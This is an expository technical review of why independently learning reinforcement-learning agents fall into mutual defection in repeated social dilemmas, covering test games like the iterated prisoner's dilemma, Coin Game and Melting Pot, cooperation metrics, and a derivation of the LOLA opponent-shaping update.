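# Learning to cooperate in repeated social dilemmas: opponent-aware learning rules, social rewards and the problem of scale

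## Why agents that learn independently end in mutual defection

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. For example, when fishing boats share a stock, each earns more by catching more, but the stock collapses if they all do. When the same players meet repeatedly, cooperating can be in each player's interest, because the others may later punish a player who defects. Economists, political scientists and biologists have studied these repeated dilemmas for decades. Computer scientists began studying them in the 1990s, asking what happens when the players are programs that each learn by trial and error to increase their own reward.

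In multi-agent reinforcement learning, agents that learn independently tend to settle into mutual defection, even in repeated games where each would earn more if they cooperated. Most methods for building cooperative learners start from some diagnosis of why this happens.

The standard test case is the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), in which two players play the prisoner's dilemma over and over. In each round both choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, used these payoffs, with player 1's payoff first in each cell:

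| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | -1, -1 | -3, 0 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 0, -3 | -2, -2 |

Each player's payoff starts at -2, falls by 1 if that player cooperates, and rises by 2 if the other one does. Mutual defection gives each player -2, mutual cooperation gives each -2 - 1 + 2 = -1, a lone defector gets -2 + 2 = 0, and a lone cooperator gets -2 - 1 = -3. A player's own cooperation therefore lowers its payoff by 1 whatever the other does, and only the other's cooperation raises it.

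Not every prisoner's dilemma splits this neatly. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) gives the general definition, in which a player does best by defecting alone, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection and cooperating alone. The baseline of -2 is also arbitrary. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) adds 2 to every payoff, so that mutual defection gives each player 0 and mutual cooperation gives each player 1, without changing how the actions compare.

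### Policies, returns and equilibria

A policy is the rule, with adjustable parameters, by which an agent picks actions from what it has observed. To reward cooperation or punish defection, a policy has to remember something. A memory-one policy remembers only the last round, and five probabilities describe it completely: the chance of cooperating in the opening round, and the chance of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the round before. Several famous strategies fit into this format (C stands for cooperate, D for defect, and the player's own move comes first):

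| Policy | Opening | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pavlov | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects, then defects in every later round. Pavlov keeps its last move if that went well and changes it if it went badly. A learning agent usually starts with intermediate probabilities of cooperating, such as 0.4 or 0.7, and adjusts them.

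The agent tries to raise its discounted return, the sum of its rewards over all rounds, with a reward t rounds ahead multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value makes the agent more patient. Foerster and colleagues set it to 0.96 in the IPD because cooperation needs a long horizon. Multiplying the sum by 1 - γ converts it to an average per round, which is easier to read.

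Consider an agent whose partner plays tit-for-tat. If the agent always cooperates, it gets -1 every round. If it always defects, it gets 0 in the first round and -2 in every round after that, a discounted average of -2γ. Always cooperating is therefore at least as good when γ is at least 1/2. At γ = 0.96, it averages -1, while always defecting averages -1.92. Each act of cooperation lowers the agent's payoff by 1 now and raises it by 2 in the next round, which is worth 2γ now. This holds in every round, so when γ is at least 1/2, no mix of cooperation and defection does better than always cooperating.

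So two tit-for-tat players with γ of at least 1/2 form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can raise its return by changing its policy alone. In a single round, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Repetition adds cooperative equilibria, but mutual defection remains one, because cooperating with a partner who defects no matter what only lowers a player's payoff by 1 each round.

The IPD has many more equilibria. The folk theorem, a family of results in game theory, shows that when players are patient enough, almost any combination of average payoffs can arise in a Nash equilibrium if it gives each player more than it could secure by itself. In the IPD a player can secure -2 by always defecting, so there are equilibria with average payoffs from -2 to -1 for each player, as well as some with unequal payoffs. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) point out in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive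 Strategies in Iterated Games* that having so many equilibria makes cooperation possible but leaves the outcome open. The folk theorem doesn't describe how learning players reach an equilibrium.

### What naive learners do

Write V₁(θ₁, θ₂) for player 1's expected return when the two players' policies have parameters θ₁ and θ₂. The gradient of V₁ with respect to θ₁ is the direction in which a small change of player 1's own parameters raises its return fastest. Policy-gradient learning takes a small step in that direction, observes or computes the new gradient, and repeats:

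θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∂V₁/∂θ₁

where δ is the step size. In the memory-one IPD a computer can work out the gradient exactly. In larger games the agent estimates it from sampled play, by making actions more likely when good returns followed them. An agent that learns this way while treating θ₂ as fixed is a naive learner. Usually its partner is a naive learner as well, and changes θ₂ at the same time.

Foerster and colleagues trained two naive learners together 50 times from random starting policies. The agents ended with an average reward of -1.98 per round, close to the -2 they would get from mutual defection in every round. The average was the same with exact and sampled gradients, so noise in the gradient estimates cannot explain the result.

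The failure doesn't depend on gradients either. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) used a cruder learner, which tries a small change to its memory-one policy and keeps the change if it gives a higher payoff against the partner's current policy. With a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, which gives the same game apart from the baseline payoff, about 6% of 100,000 randomly started pairs reached mutual cooperation, and the great majority ended in mutual defection. Pairs that started in mutual defection never left it at any benefit-to-cost ratio tested.

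Longer memory alone does not make independent learners cooperate. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) gave their agents policies that read the whole history of a 100-round game. Agents that trained only against one another still collapsed to mutual defection.

Mutual defection is the expected equilibrium when agents have no memory, because they cannot reciprocate. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026), four training methods, with 25 runs each, all ended at mutual defection in a short version of the game without memory or communication. The paper treats this test as uninformative about its hypothesis. The interesting failures are those in which the agents could have represented tit-for-tat but did not learn it.

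### Why the gradient points towards defection

Wolfe and Plotkin make the cause easy to see by reducing the policy to two probabilities: p, the chance of cooperating after the other player cooperated, and q, the chance of cooperating after the other player defected. The difference r = p - q measures how strongly a player reciprocates. It is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for a player who ignores the other's moves, such as one who always cooperates or always defects.

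Suppose the game is long and discounting negligible, and player 1 cooperates in a share x₁ of the rounds. Player 2 cooperates with probability q₂ after a defection and with a probability higher by r₂ after a cooperation, so its own share of cooperative rounds is

x₂ = q₂ + r₂x₁.

Player 1's average payoff is -2 + 2x₂ - x₁, from the split into baseline, benefit and cost. Substituting for x₂ gives

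-2 + 2q₂ + (2r₂ - 1)x₁.

Only the last term depends on what player 1 does. Player 1 gains by cooperating more if player 2's reciprocity r₂ is above 1/2, and by cooperating less if it is below 1/2. For a general benefit b and cost c, the threshold is c/b. With discounting, the factor becomes 2γr₂ - 1 because the benefit arrives one round late. A tit-for-tat partner has r₂ = 1, which gives the earlier condition that γ be at least 1/2.

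Against a partner that does not reciprocate, the gradient always points towards defection, no matter how often the partner cooperates. An agent that always cooperates has r = 0, so a naive learner learns to exploit it.

Partners with enough reciprocity are rare at the start of training. If p and q each begin at a random value between 0 and 1, r exceeds 1/2 in only one case out of eight, so most learners begin by reducing their cooperation. In the same equations, the gradient on q grows with the share of rounds in which the partner defects, and the gradient on p grows with the share in which it cooperates. As defection spreads, forgiveness (q) therefore falls quickly, while p changes more and more slowly. Once nobody cooperates, the gradient on p is zero, because the player never has a cooperative move to answer and changing how it would answer one has no effect on its return. The pair therefore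 cannot return to cooperation by following the gradient.

A naive learner also gets no credit for teaching its opponent to cooperate. Once player 1's reciprocity, r₁, exceeds 1/2, player 2's gradient points towards cooperation, and each extra unit of player 2's cooperation is worth 2 to player 1. But player 1 computes ∂V₁/∂θ₁ with θ₂ held fixed. Its gradient therefore includes the effect of changing r₁ on play against the current opponent but omits the effect on what the opponent learns next, which accounts for nearly all the value of reciprocating.

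Even meeting a strong reciprocator does not reliably help a naive learner. The learner raises both of its cooperation probabilities, p and q, so it becomes more forgiving as well as more cooperative. As q rises, the learner's own reciprocity shrinks, and if this falls below 1/2, a partner who is also learning has a reason to start defecting.

Selfish learning does not always lead to defection, however. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated a population of 2,500 learners, each of which followed the gradient of its average payoff against the whole population. The population ended at always-defect when everyone had the same learning rate, but when the rates varied widely around the same average, it ended close to generous tit-for-tat. That strategy always answers cooperation with cooperation and, at this ratio of cost to benefit, forgives about half of all defections. Forgiveness collapsed first in both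 cases. But with varied rates, the slow learners were still likely to answer cooperation with cooperation at that point, and there were enough of them to turn everyone's gradient back towards cooperation, even though the agents had no foresight or concern for others. This result is for a large population with two-number policies and does not carry over to a single pair of agents, which has no reserve of slow learners.

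Q-learning is another exception. A Q-learning agent keeps a running estimate of the long-term reward from each action in each situation and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that such agents can learn to cooperate when they play against copies of themselves. Always-defect, Pavlov and grim trigger can all be resting points of the learning process, and the algorithm's dynamics determine which one the agents reach. Tit-for-tat is not a resting point, because after a single slip two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting and average -1.5 a round, so a patient agent does better to ignore the slip than to copy it. The cooperative result for Pavlov requires a higher benefit relative to cost than in the table's game. With a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, Pavlov narrowly fails as an equilibrium,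 because defecting once against it gains 1 immediately and loses only γ in the next round.

### A poor equilibrium and a moving target

Meulemans and colleagues distinguish two difficulties, equilibrium selection and non-stationarity. Equilibrium selection is a problem because the folk theorem guarantees many equilibria, many of them bad, so proving that agents converge to an equilibrium does not show that the outcome is good. Non-stationarity is a problem because standard reinforcement learning assumes that the environment follows fixed rules, but an agent's environment includes the other agents, which change as they learn. An action that once earned a high reward may later earn a low one for reasons the agent cannot find in its own behaviour.

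The early experiments largely separate the two difficulties. In *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) had various Q-learners play the game against tit-for-tat and against other Q-learners. Tit-for-tat never changes, so it is a stationary environment, and every learner found the optimal reply to it. They all had trouble against another learner. Agents with longer history windows, lookup tables and longer exploration did best, but the researchers attributed the trouble to the partner's own adaptation and its lack of a built-in policy for encouraging cooperation.

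Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied two agents that received the same reward for every joint action, so their interests never conflicted. Independent learners, which ignore the other agent, still sometimes converged to an inferior equilibrium. In one game, the best outcomes required the agents to match their choices, and a mismatch brought a heavy penalty. While both agents were still exploring at random, they were often penalized for choosing the actions that could lead to the best outcomes, so they learned to avoid them. With a penalty of -100, they almost always settled on a safe pair of actions with a mediocre reward. Agents that observed each other's moves and learned the value of joint actions did not do much better. These results are good evidence that learners can miss the better equilibrium even in games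 that, unlike social dilemmas, give neither agent a reason to defect.

Solving one difficulty can leave the other in place. If both players in the IPD slow their learning by the same factor, each faces a more stable environment, but always-defect is still an equilibrium. Training all the agents together, with shared information, avoids the moving target. Meulemans and colleagues note that this usually takes too many resources, and it is impossible when different people develop the agents separately.

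Each agent also has some influence over how its non-stationary environment changes, because its actions are part of the experience from which the others learn. A naive learner makes no use of this influence. Foerster and colleagues designed their learning rule, LOLA, to exploit it.

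## Choosing a test game and deciding what counts as cooperation

The game researchers choose to test a learning rule such as LOLA affects what a success means. In the IPD, cooperating is one of two actions, so researchers can count how often an agent does it. In larger games, agents walk around, collect things and fire beams at each other, and researchers have to decide which patterns of behaviour count as cooperation.

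### Other games with two actions

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use four letters for the payoffs of a two-action game: R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, S for a lone cooperator and T for a lone defector. They count the game as a social dilemma if it meets these conditions:

- R > P and R > S.
- 2R > T + S, so that steady cooperation pays more than taking turns at exploiting each other.
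- T > R (greed), or P > S (fear), or both.

This definition is a little wider than the usual one, because it admits games in which defecting pays only against some partners. Their three standard examples are:

| Game | R | S | T | P | Reason to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | Greed and fear |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | Greed |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | Fear |

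If a partner in Stag Hunt cooperates with probability x, cooperating earns 4x on average and defecting earns 1 + 2x, so cooperating is better when x is above 1/2. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even in a single round. Naive learners can reach it if they start out cooperative enough, so cooperation in Stag Hunt is not evidence that an agent reciprocates.

In Chicken, if the partner cooperates with probability x, cooperating earns 1 + 2x and defecting earns 4x, so defecting is better when x is above 1/2. The best reply to a partner who always defects is to cooperate. An agent that can steer its partner's learning may therefore do best by teaching the partner to give way, so Chicken is useful for testing whether a method produces mutual cooperation or bullying.

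Iterated matching pennies is a zero-sum game, so it contains no social dilemma. Each player shows heads or tails, and one wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal probability. The game is a useful control because a learning rule cannot do well in it through a bias towards cooperation. But average reward is a poor measure here. When Foerster and colleagues trained naive learners with exact gradients 50 times, the agents averaged 0, as they would in equilibrium, but never ended up playing the equilibrium strategies. Most of their policies were nearly deterministic and so easy to exploit.

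### Coin Game

Coin Game spreads the conflict of the IPD over many steps. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) introduced the original version, in which two agents move around a 5×5 board where coins appear. Each agent has a colour, and each coin has the colour of one of them. An agent earns 1 for moving onto any coin, but if the coin has the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. A game lasts 500 steps on average.

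Let m be the share of collected coins that match their collector's colour. Each coin adds 1 to the pair's total and each mismatch subtracts 2, so the total per coin is

1 - 2(1 - m) = 2m - 1.

Agents that collect coins of either colour match their own colour half the time and have an expected reward of 0. Agents that take only their own colour get 1 per coin. An agent that leaves a coin of the wrong colour gives up 1 and saves the other agent from losing 2, the same amounts that a cooperator gives up and its partner gains in the IPD. The other agent can also still collect the coin.

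Unlike the IPD, Coin Game requires agents to learn to find and reach coins while they learn whether to cooperate. Its rules vary between papers, so raw scores are hard to compare. Foerster and colleagues put one coin on the board at a time. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) used a board whose edges wrap around, and it allowed both agents to collect a coin if they reached it together.

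Khan and colleagues also argue that Coin Game is a poor test of memory. Lerer and Peysakhovich had reasoned that an agent needs memory to sustain cooperation, because the current board doesn't show what its partner did. Khan and colleagues found that it often does. For example, if both agents and a coin are on the same square, both have very likely just gone for the same coin, so one of them was defecting. In their tests, an agent without memory did about as well as one that remembered earlier games. This result may not hold for every version of the game, since in theirs a new coin appears as soon as an agent takes one.

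They also found that, in studies of opponent shaping, an agent that already knows the game can take every coin before a beginner gets there. The beginner then learns nothing, and the experienced agent scores well without shaping anyone. They suggest checking that beginners can still learn when their partner is a fully trained naive learner.

### When cooperation takes many steps

Leibo and colleagues introduced sequential social dilemmas, in which cooperation and defection are properties of policies rather than single actions. Their two games, Gathering and Wolfpack, each have two players and last 1,000 steps, and each agent sees only the part of the map in front of it.

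In Gathering, the players earn 1 point for each apple they collect, and apples grow back after a delay. A player can also fire a beam, and a rival hit twice leaves the game for a while. Hitting a rival earns nothing directly, but it leaves more apples for the shooter. The researchers measured defection by how often a player fired while both were in the game.

In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one touches it, every wolf within a set distance gets a reward, and the reward is higher if both are there. The measure of cooperation is the average number of wolves present at a capture. Some agents learned to meet first and then hunt together, while others learned to find the prey and wait for their partner.

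These measures are continuous, so the researchers must choose cut-offs. A policy that fires less often than a lower threshold counts as cooperative, one that fires more often than an upper threshold counts as defecting, and those in between count as neither. To test whether the game is a social dilemma, Leibo and colleagues took peaceful policies from agents trained where apples were plentiful and removals were short, and aggressive ones from agents trained under the opposite conditions. They paired these policies in every combination, averaged the returns to get R, P, S and T, and checked these values against the inequalities. Most of the Gathering settings that passed were prisoner's dilemmas. Wolfpack produced all three games in the table above, depending on its settings.

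A payoff table of this kind describes only the policies used to build it, not how hard they are to learn. When Leibo and colleagues gave the agents larger neural networks, the agents defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. They explain this by the difficulty of the skills involved, since defecting in Gathering requires aiming at a moving rival, which is harder than picking apples, whereas in Wolfpack it is harder to cooperate by hunting together than to hunt alone. More patient agents defected more readily in both games, although patience favours cooperation with a reciprocator in the IPD. In Gathering this is probably because the benefit of removing a rival comes only later.

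### More than two players

With five players, a full payoff table needs five dimensions. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) instead uses a Schelling diagram, which plots a player's payoff against the number of others who cooperate, with one curve for cooperators and one for defectors.

Take a game with N players and two separate sets of policies, one of which counts as cooperation and the other as defection. Let R_c(k) be the average payoff of a cooperator when k of the other N - 1 players cooperate and the rest defect, and let R_d(k) be the payoff of a defector in the same situation. (The paper's own notation sometimes includes the player in the count, but the conditions make sense only if k counts the others.) The game is a sequential social dilemma if:

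1. R_c(N - 1) > R_d(0): everyone prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
2. R_c(N - 1) > R_c(0): a cooperator prefers cooperating partners to defecting ones.
3. R_d(k) > R_c(k) when k is small enough (fear), or when k is large enough (greed), or both.

For example, suppose each cooperator among five players gives up 1 and gives each of the other four 0.5. With k other cooperators, a defector gets R_d(k) = 0.5k and a cooperator gets R_c(k) = 0.5k - 1. If everyone cooperates, each player gets 1; if nobody does, each gets 0; and a lone cooperator gets -1. Defecting always yields 1 more than cooperating, so the game has both fear and greed.

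With two players, these conditions become those of Leibo and colleagues, except that 2R > T + S is missing. The N-player definition therefore includes games in which players would do better by taking turns defecting than by always cooperating.

Hughes and colleagues applied the definition to two five-player games, Cleanup and Harvest. In both games, apples are worth 1 reward each and players see a 15×15 window of the map. A player can also fine another, which reduces its own reward by 1 and the other player's by 50.

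In Cleanup, apples grow in a field, but waste building up in a river some distance away slows their growth and, at a high enough level, stops it. Each game starts with waste just above that level, so no one can eat until someone cleans the river. Cleaning earns no reward, and an agent can't collect apples while at the river. Cleanup is therefore a public goods dilemma, in which individuals give something up to provide something that everyone shares.

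Harvest is a commons dilemma, in which individuals are tempted to use up a shared resource. At each step, an apple regrows in an empty spot with probability 0.05 if there are at least three apples within a distance of 2, 0.02 if there are two, 0.005 if there is one and 0 if there are none, so a patch stripped bare never recovers. Cooperating therefore means leaving apples alone where they are sparse, while in Cleanup it means actively doing something. In both games, defecting brings an immediate reward and the damage comes later.

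Nobody can work out the payoff curves of such games by hand, so Hughes and colleagues estimated them by training agents with restricted options. In Harvest, they made some agents cooperate by preventing them from taking apples in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they made some agents free-ride by removing their ability to clean, and encouraged the others to clean with a small reward for the group's success. The average returns for each number of cooperators met the conditions in both games.

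This is good evidence that the games contain a social dilemma, but it isn't the proof that Hughes and colleagues claim. The curves depend on how well each group of agents learned and on the restrictions the researchers chose. They also describe only fixed roles, so the diagram leaves out a player who cleans as long as others do, which is the kind of reciprocity opponent-aware methods are meant to produce.

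### Scoring agents among unfamiliar partners

Agents that train together can adapt to each other's habits and then fail with other agents. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, built a suite of games to test for this. Melting Pot separates the physical world of a game, called the substrate, from the agents in it. Researchers may train their own agents, the focal population, in the substrate for as long as they like. The focal agents then play in the same substrate with a background population they have never met. The substrate and background population together form a test scenario, in which no training takes place. The score is the average return of the focal agents alone.

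When focal agents are in the majority (resident mode), the scenario usually tests whether they keep cooperating with a few strangers present. When they are in the minority (visitor mode), it can test whether they learn and follow the strangers' conventions. A universalization test fills every place with copies of a single focal agent, to see what would happen if everyone behaved as it does.

Melting Pot draws the focal agents independently, which penalizes a fixed division of labour. For example, a group might learn to play five-player Cleanup with two agents that always clean and three that always harvest. Five independent draws from this group contain no cleaner with probability (3/5)^5, or about 8%, and then no agent gets any apples, as always happens with five copies of one harvester.

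The original Melting Pot suite had over 80 test scenarios, with 2 to 16 players. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to over 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios. The substrates include Coin Game, Cleanup, a family of Harvest games and spatial versions of the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt. In the spatial versions, players collect tokens that represent cooperating or defecting, and are rewarded according to the tokens they hold when they meet. In the two-player version that Khan and colleagues used, an agent with one cooperate token and three defect tokens cooperates with probability 1/4. *SocialJax* (2025) introduced another evaluation suite for sequential social dilemmas.

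Melting Pot's main score does not measure cooperation directly, because focal agents can also raise it by exploiting the background agents. Agapiou and colleagues suggest tracking the background agents' average return, and how equally they share it, as secondary measures. An agent that shapes its opponents benefits by changing what they learn, but no agent learns during a test scenario. The suite can therefore show whether such an agent's final policy works with strangers, but not whether the agent can successfully influence learners.

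### What each measure misses

The most common measure is collective return, the sum of all agents' rewards, which Hughes and colleagues divide by the length of the game. It doesn't show how the rewards are divided among the agents. In Coin Game, Khan and colleagues' agent averaged 4.63 per game against a naive learner, which averaged -3.35. Their total of 1.28 is higher than the 0.73 of two naive learners trained together, even though the naive learner facing Khan and colleagues' agent did far worse. Collective return is also always zero in games like matching pennies, so it cannot serve as a common score in Melting Pot. It may be a poor training goal too, because in the 2021 Melting Pot experiments, agents trained to maximise it often did worse with unfamiliar agents than agents trained on their own rewards did.

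The share of matching coins is easier to interpret, and Foerster and colleagues used it to judge LOLA in Coin Game. But it does not measure how many coins the agents collected, and averaging it over the pair can hide exploitation. Suppose each agent collects half the coins and 75% of all coins match. If both agents match 75% of the time, each earns 0.25 per coin collected by the pair. If one always matches and the other collects coins regardless of color, the first earns 0 and the second 0.5.

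Hughes and colleagues add a measure of equality based on the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. If Rⁱ is agent i's return over the whole game,

E = 1 - (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rⁱ - Rʲ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rⁱ).

E is 1 when everyone earns the same positive amount, however small, and 0.2 when one of five agents takes everything. The formula works only when returns are not negative, so it does not suit Coin Game, where the pair with returns of 4.63 and -3.35 would score about -2.1. E is undefined when the returns sum to zero.

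Their sustainability measure is the average time at which agents receive rewards. In a game of 1,000 steps, a group that harvests steadily scores about 500, and one that collects every apple in the first 100 steps scores about 50 or less. The measure ignores how many apples agents collect, so a group that finds only a few late scores higher than one that collects many throughout. They also count the waste that agents remove in Cleanup, which shows the total amount of cleaning but not whether agents shared the work.

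None of these measures shows whether an agent would respond if its partner stopped cooperating. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested this by pairing each policy X with a policy C, trained to maximise the sum of both players' rewards, and a policy D, trained to maximise only its own. Write S₁(X, Y) for the return of a player using X against a partner using Y, and S₂(X, Y) for the partner's return. Their three scores are:

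- SelfMatch = S₁(X, X), the payoff with a copy of oneself.
- Safety = S₁(X, D) - S₁(D, D), which is negative if a defector can exploit X.
- IncentC = S₂(X, C) - S₂(X, D), what a partner gains by cooperating with X instead of defecting.

The scores are easy to work out for the IPD, using long-run averages per round. The table sets them beside Lerer and Peysakhovich's results for whole games of Coin Game:

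| Game and policy | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPD: always cooperate | -1 | -1 | -1 |
| IPD: always defect | -2 | 0 | -1 |
| IPD: tit-for-tat | -1 | 0 | 1 |
| Coin Game: C | 68 | -58 | -41 |
| Coin Game: D | 2 | 0 | -58 |
| Coin Game: amTFT | 63 | -16 | 33 |

The policy amTFT adapts tit-for-tat to larger games. When each policy plays a copy of itself, amTFT earns slightly less than the unconditional cooperator. Judged by self-play alone, the unconditional cooperator therefore looks better, even though its partner can earn 41 more by defecting. In the IPD, always-cooperate and tit-for-tat both average -1 in self-play, so these scores cannot distinguish them. A high self-play return shows that agents cooperate with partners who cooperate, but not how they behave with other partners.

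The three scores cover only two replies, and a partner might find a third with a higher payoff than both. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore also trained new selfish learners against fixed policies in Coin Game. The learners came to exploit the unconditional cooperator but learned to cooperate with amTFT. A positive IncentC also does not imply fairness, since extortion too makes cooperation the partner's best reply.

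A policy can also fail because it mistakes cooperation for defection. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested a version of grim trigger that defected permanently once its partner's action differed from the one its own cooperative policy would have chosen. It scored 2, 0 and -59 in Coin Game, almost the same as D, because harmless differences in how a partner moved triggered it. In *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) used the same three measures in other games. They assume that any cooperative policy for one player works with any cooperative policy for the other. Where this is false, the agents must also agree on how to cooperate.

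### What makes a game small

Four questions help in judging how far a result is likely to extend:

1. How many players are there? In the IPD, a player can direct its response at the only other player. In the five-player example above, cooperating costs 1 and each player who returns the favour gives back 0.5, so it pays only if more than two of the other four do so. In Cleanup, an agent that stops cleaning punishes cooperators and defectors alike.
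2. How long is the horizon? A defection in the IPD takes one action, and the partner can answer it in the next round. In Harvest, the loss from taking a patch's last apples is spread over the rest of a 1,000-step game, so the agents have to connect events that lie far apart.
3. What can the agents observe? Players in the IPD see every move. In Gathering or Cleanup, a partner may defect outside an agent's field of view. Conversely, a game can look large and still be easy in this respect, as when the board in Coin Game gives away what just happened.
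4. How many ways are there to cooperate? The IPD has one cooperative action. In Wolfpack, two agents may both be willing to cooperate and still fail if each finds a different prey-side spot and waits there for the other. In Cleanup, a group has to settle who cleans and when, and two groups that have each solved this may not be able to work together.

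## Deriving an update that anticipates the opponent's learning

An agent using Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA) improves the return it would get after the opponent's next learning step, taking into account that its own policy affects the direction of that step. A naive learner instead improves its return against the opponent's current policy. A LOLA agent still optimises only its own reward, so if two of them end up cooperating, it is because cooperation gives each a higher return.

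### From one anticipated step to a learning rule

Write ∇₁ and ∇₂ for the gradients with respect to the two agents' parameters, θ₁ and θ₂. Agent 1 assumes that agent 2 is a naive learner, so agent 2's next step will be

Δθ₂ = η · ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂).

The look-ahead rate η is the learning rate that agent 1 assumes agent 2 has. *COLA* (2022) points out that it can differ from agent 2's actual learning rate. The step depends on θ₁ as well as θ₂, because what agent 2 gains by changing its policy depends on how agent 1 plays.

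Agent 1 now tries to maximise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) instead of V₁(θ₁, θ₂). Foerster and colleagues assume that it knows only the values and derivatives at the current parameters, so they approximate the new objective with a first-order Taylor expansion, which is accurate when the step is small:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂).

The second term multiplies the change in each of agent 2's parameters by the rate at which agent 1's return changes with that parameter, and adds up the results.

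To improve this objective, agent 1 needs its gradient with respect to θ₁. Both factors of the second term depend on θ₁, so the product rule gives two terms. After substituting the naive step for Δθ₂, the full gradient is

∇₁V₁ + η (∇₁∇₂V₂) ∇₂V₁ + η (∇₁∇₂V₁) ∇₂V₂.

Here ∇₁∇₂V₂ is a matrix of second derivatives, with a row for each of agent 1's parameters and a column for each of agent 2's. Foerster and colleagues drop the last term, which leaves the LOLA rule:

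θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₁∇₂V₂) ∇₂V₁.

The first part is the naive update with step size δ. The second part, the second-order term, has two factors. The factor ∇₂V₁ measures how agent 1's return changes when agent 2's policy changes, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how agent 2's learning step changes when agent 1's policy changes. OpenAI's announcement of the method, *Learning to model other minds* (2017), describes the product of the two factors as a measure of how agent 1 can alter agent 2's learning step to its own benefit.

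The dropped term captures how agent 1's own policy affects the value to it of a given change in agent 2. Foerster and colleagues omitted it to focus on shaping the direction of the opponent's learning, and left the term's effect to future work. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) later found that stability requires both terms.

In 2010, Zhang and Lesser proposed a method, later called LookAhead, that also predicts the opponent's next step. But it treats the predicted step as fixed and chooses the best response to it, so its gradient includes the term that LOLA drops but not the one LOLA keeps.

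The derivation works for any number of agents, with a second-order term for each opponent. An agent can also assume that its opponent is a first-order LOLA agent, and replace the opponent's naive step with a LOLA step. This second-order LOLA needs third derivatives, which are usually too noisy to estimate from sampled play. Foerster and colleagues therefore tried it only where they could compute the returns exactly.

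### A worked example of learning to reciprocate

A simplified IPD shows what the second-order term does. Suppose agent 2 cooperates with probability y in every round, regardless of what agent 1 does. Agent 1 cooperates with probability q after agent 2 defects and q + r after agent 2 cooperates, so r measures how strongly agent 1 reciprocates. In the first round, agent 1 has no move to respond to and cooperates with probability q.

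The opening round has a weight of 1 - γ in the discounted average, and all later rounds together have a weight of γ. Agent 1's average rate of cooperation is therefore

(1 - γ)q + γ(q + ry) = q + γry.

Each agent's average payoff is -2, plus 2 times the other's cooperation, minus its own:

V₁ = -2 + 2y - q - γry

V₂ = -2 + 2(q + γry) - y

The naive gradient of V₁ is -1 for q and -γy for r. Both are negative, so a naive learner becomes less forgiving and less reciprocal.

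For the second-order term, agent 1 first needs the value to itself of agent 2's cooperation, which is ∂V₁/∂y = 2 - γr. It gains 2 from the cooperation and gives back γr by reciprocating. Agent 2's own gradient is ∂V₂/∂y = 2γr - 1. This rises by 2γ for each unit of r and does not depend on q at all. The LOLA term therefore adds nothing to the gradient for q, and adds

2γ(2 - γr)η

to the gradient for r. With γ = 0.96, y = 0.5 and r = 0, the numbers are:

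| Parameter | Naive gradient | LOLA term | Total when η = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q (cooperating after a defection) | -1 | 0 | -1 |
| r (reciprocity) | -0.48 | 3.84η | +0.48 |

Reciprocity rises if η is above 0.48/3.84 = 0.125. Below that rate, LOLA moves in the same direction as naive learning, but more slowly. Once r exceeds 1/(2γ), or about 0.52, agent 2's gradient becomes positive, so even a naive agent 2 starts to cooperate more. Meanwhile, agent 1 keeps lowering q. An agent with q near 0 and r near 1 answers defection with defection and cooperation with cooperation, which is tit-for-tat apart from the opening move.

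The opening move differs because agent 2 ignores agent 1's moves in this example, so agent 1 gains nothing by opening with cooperation. When both agents reciprocate, a cooperative opening raises agent 1's return, so the ordinary gradient makes it more likely.

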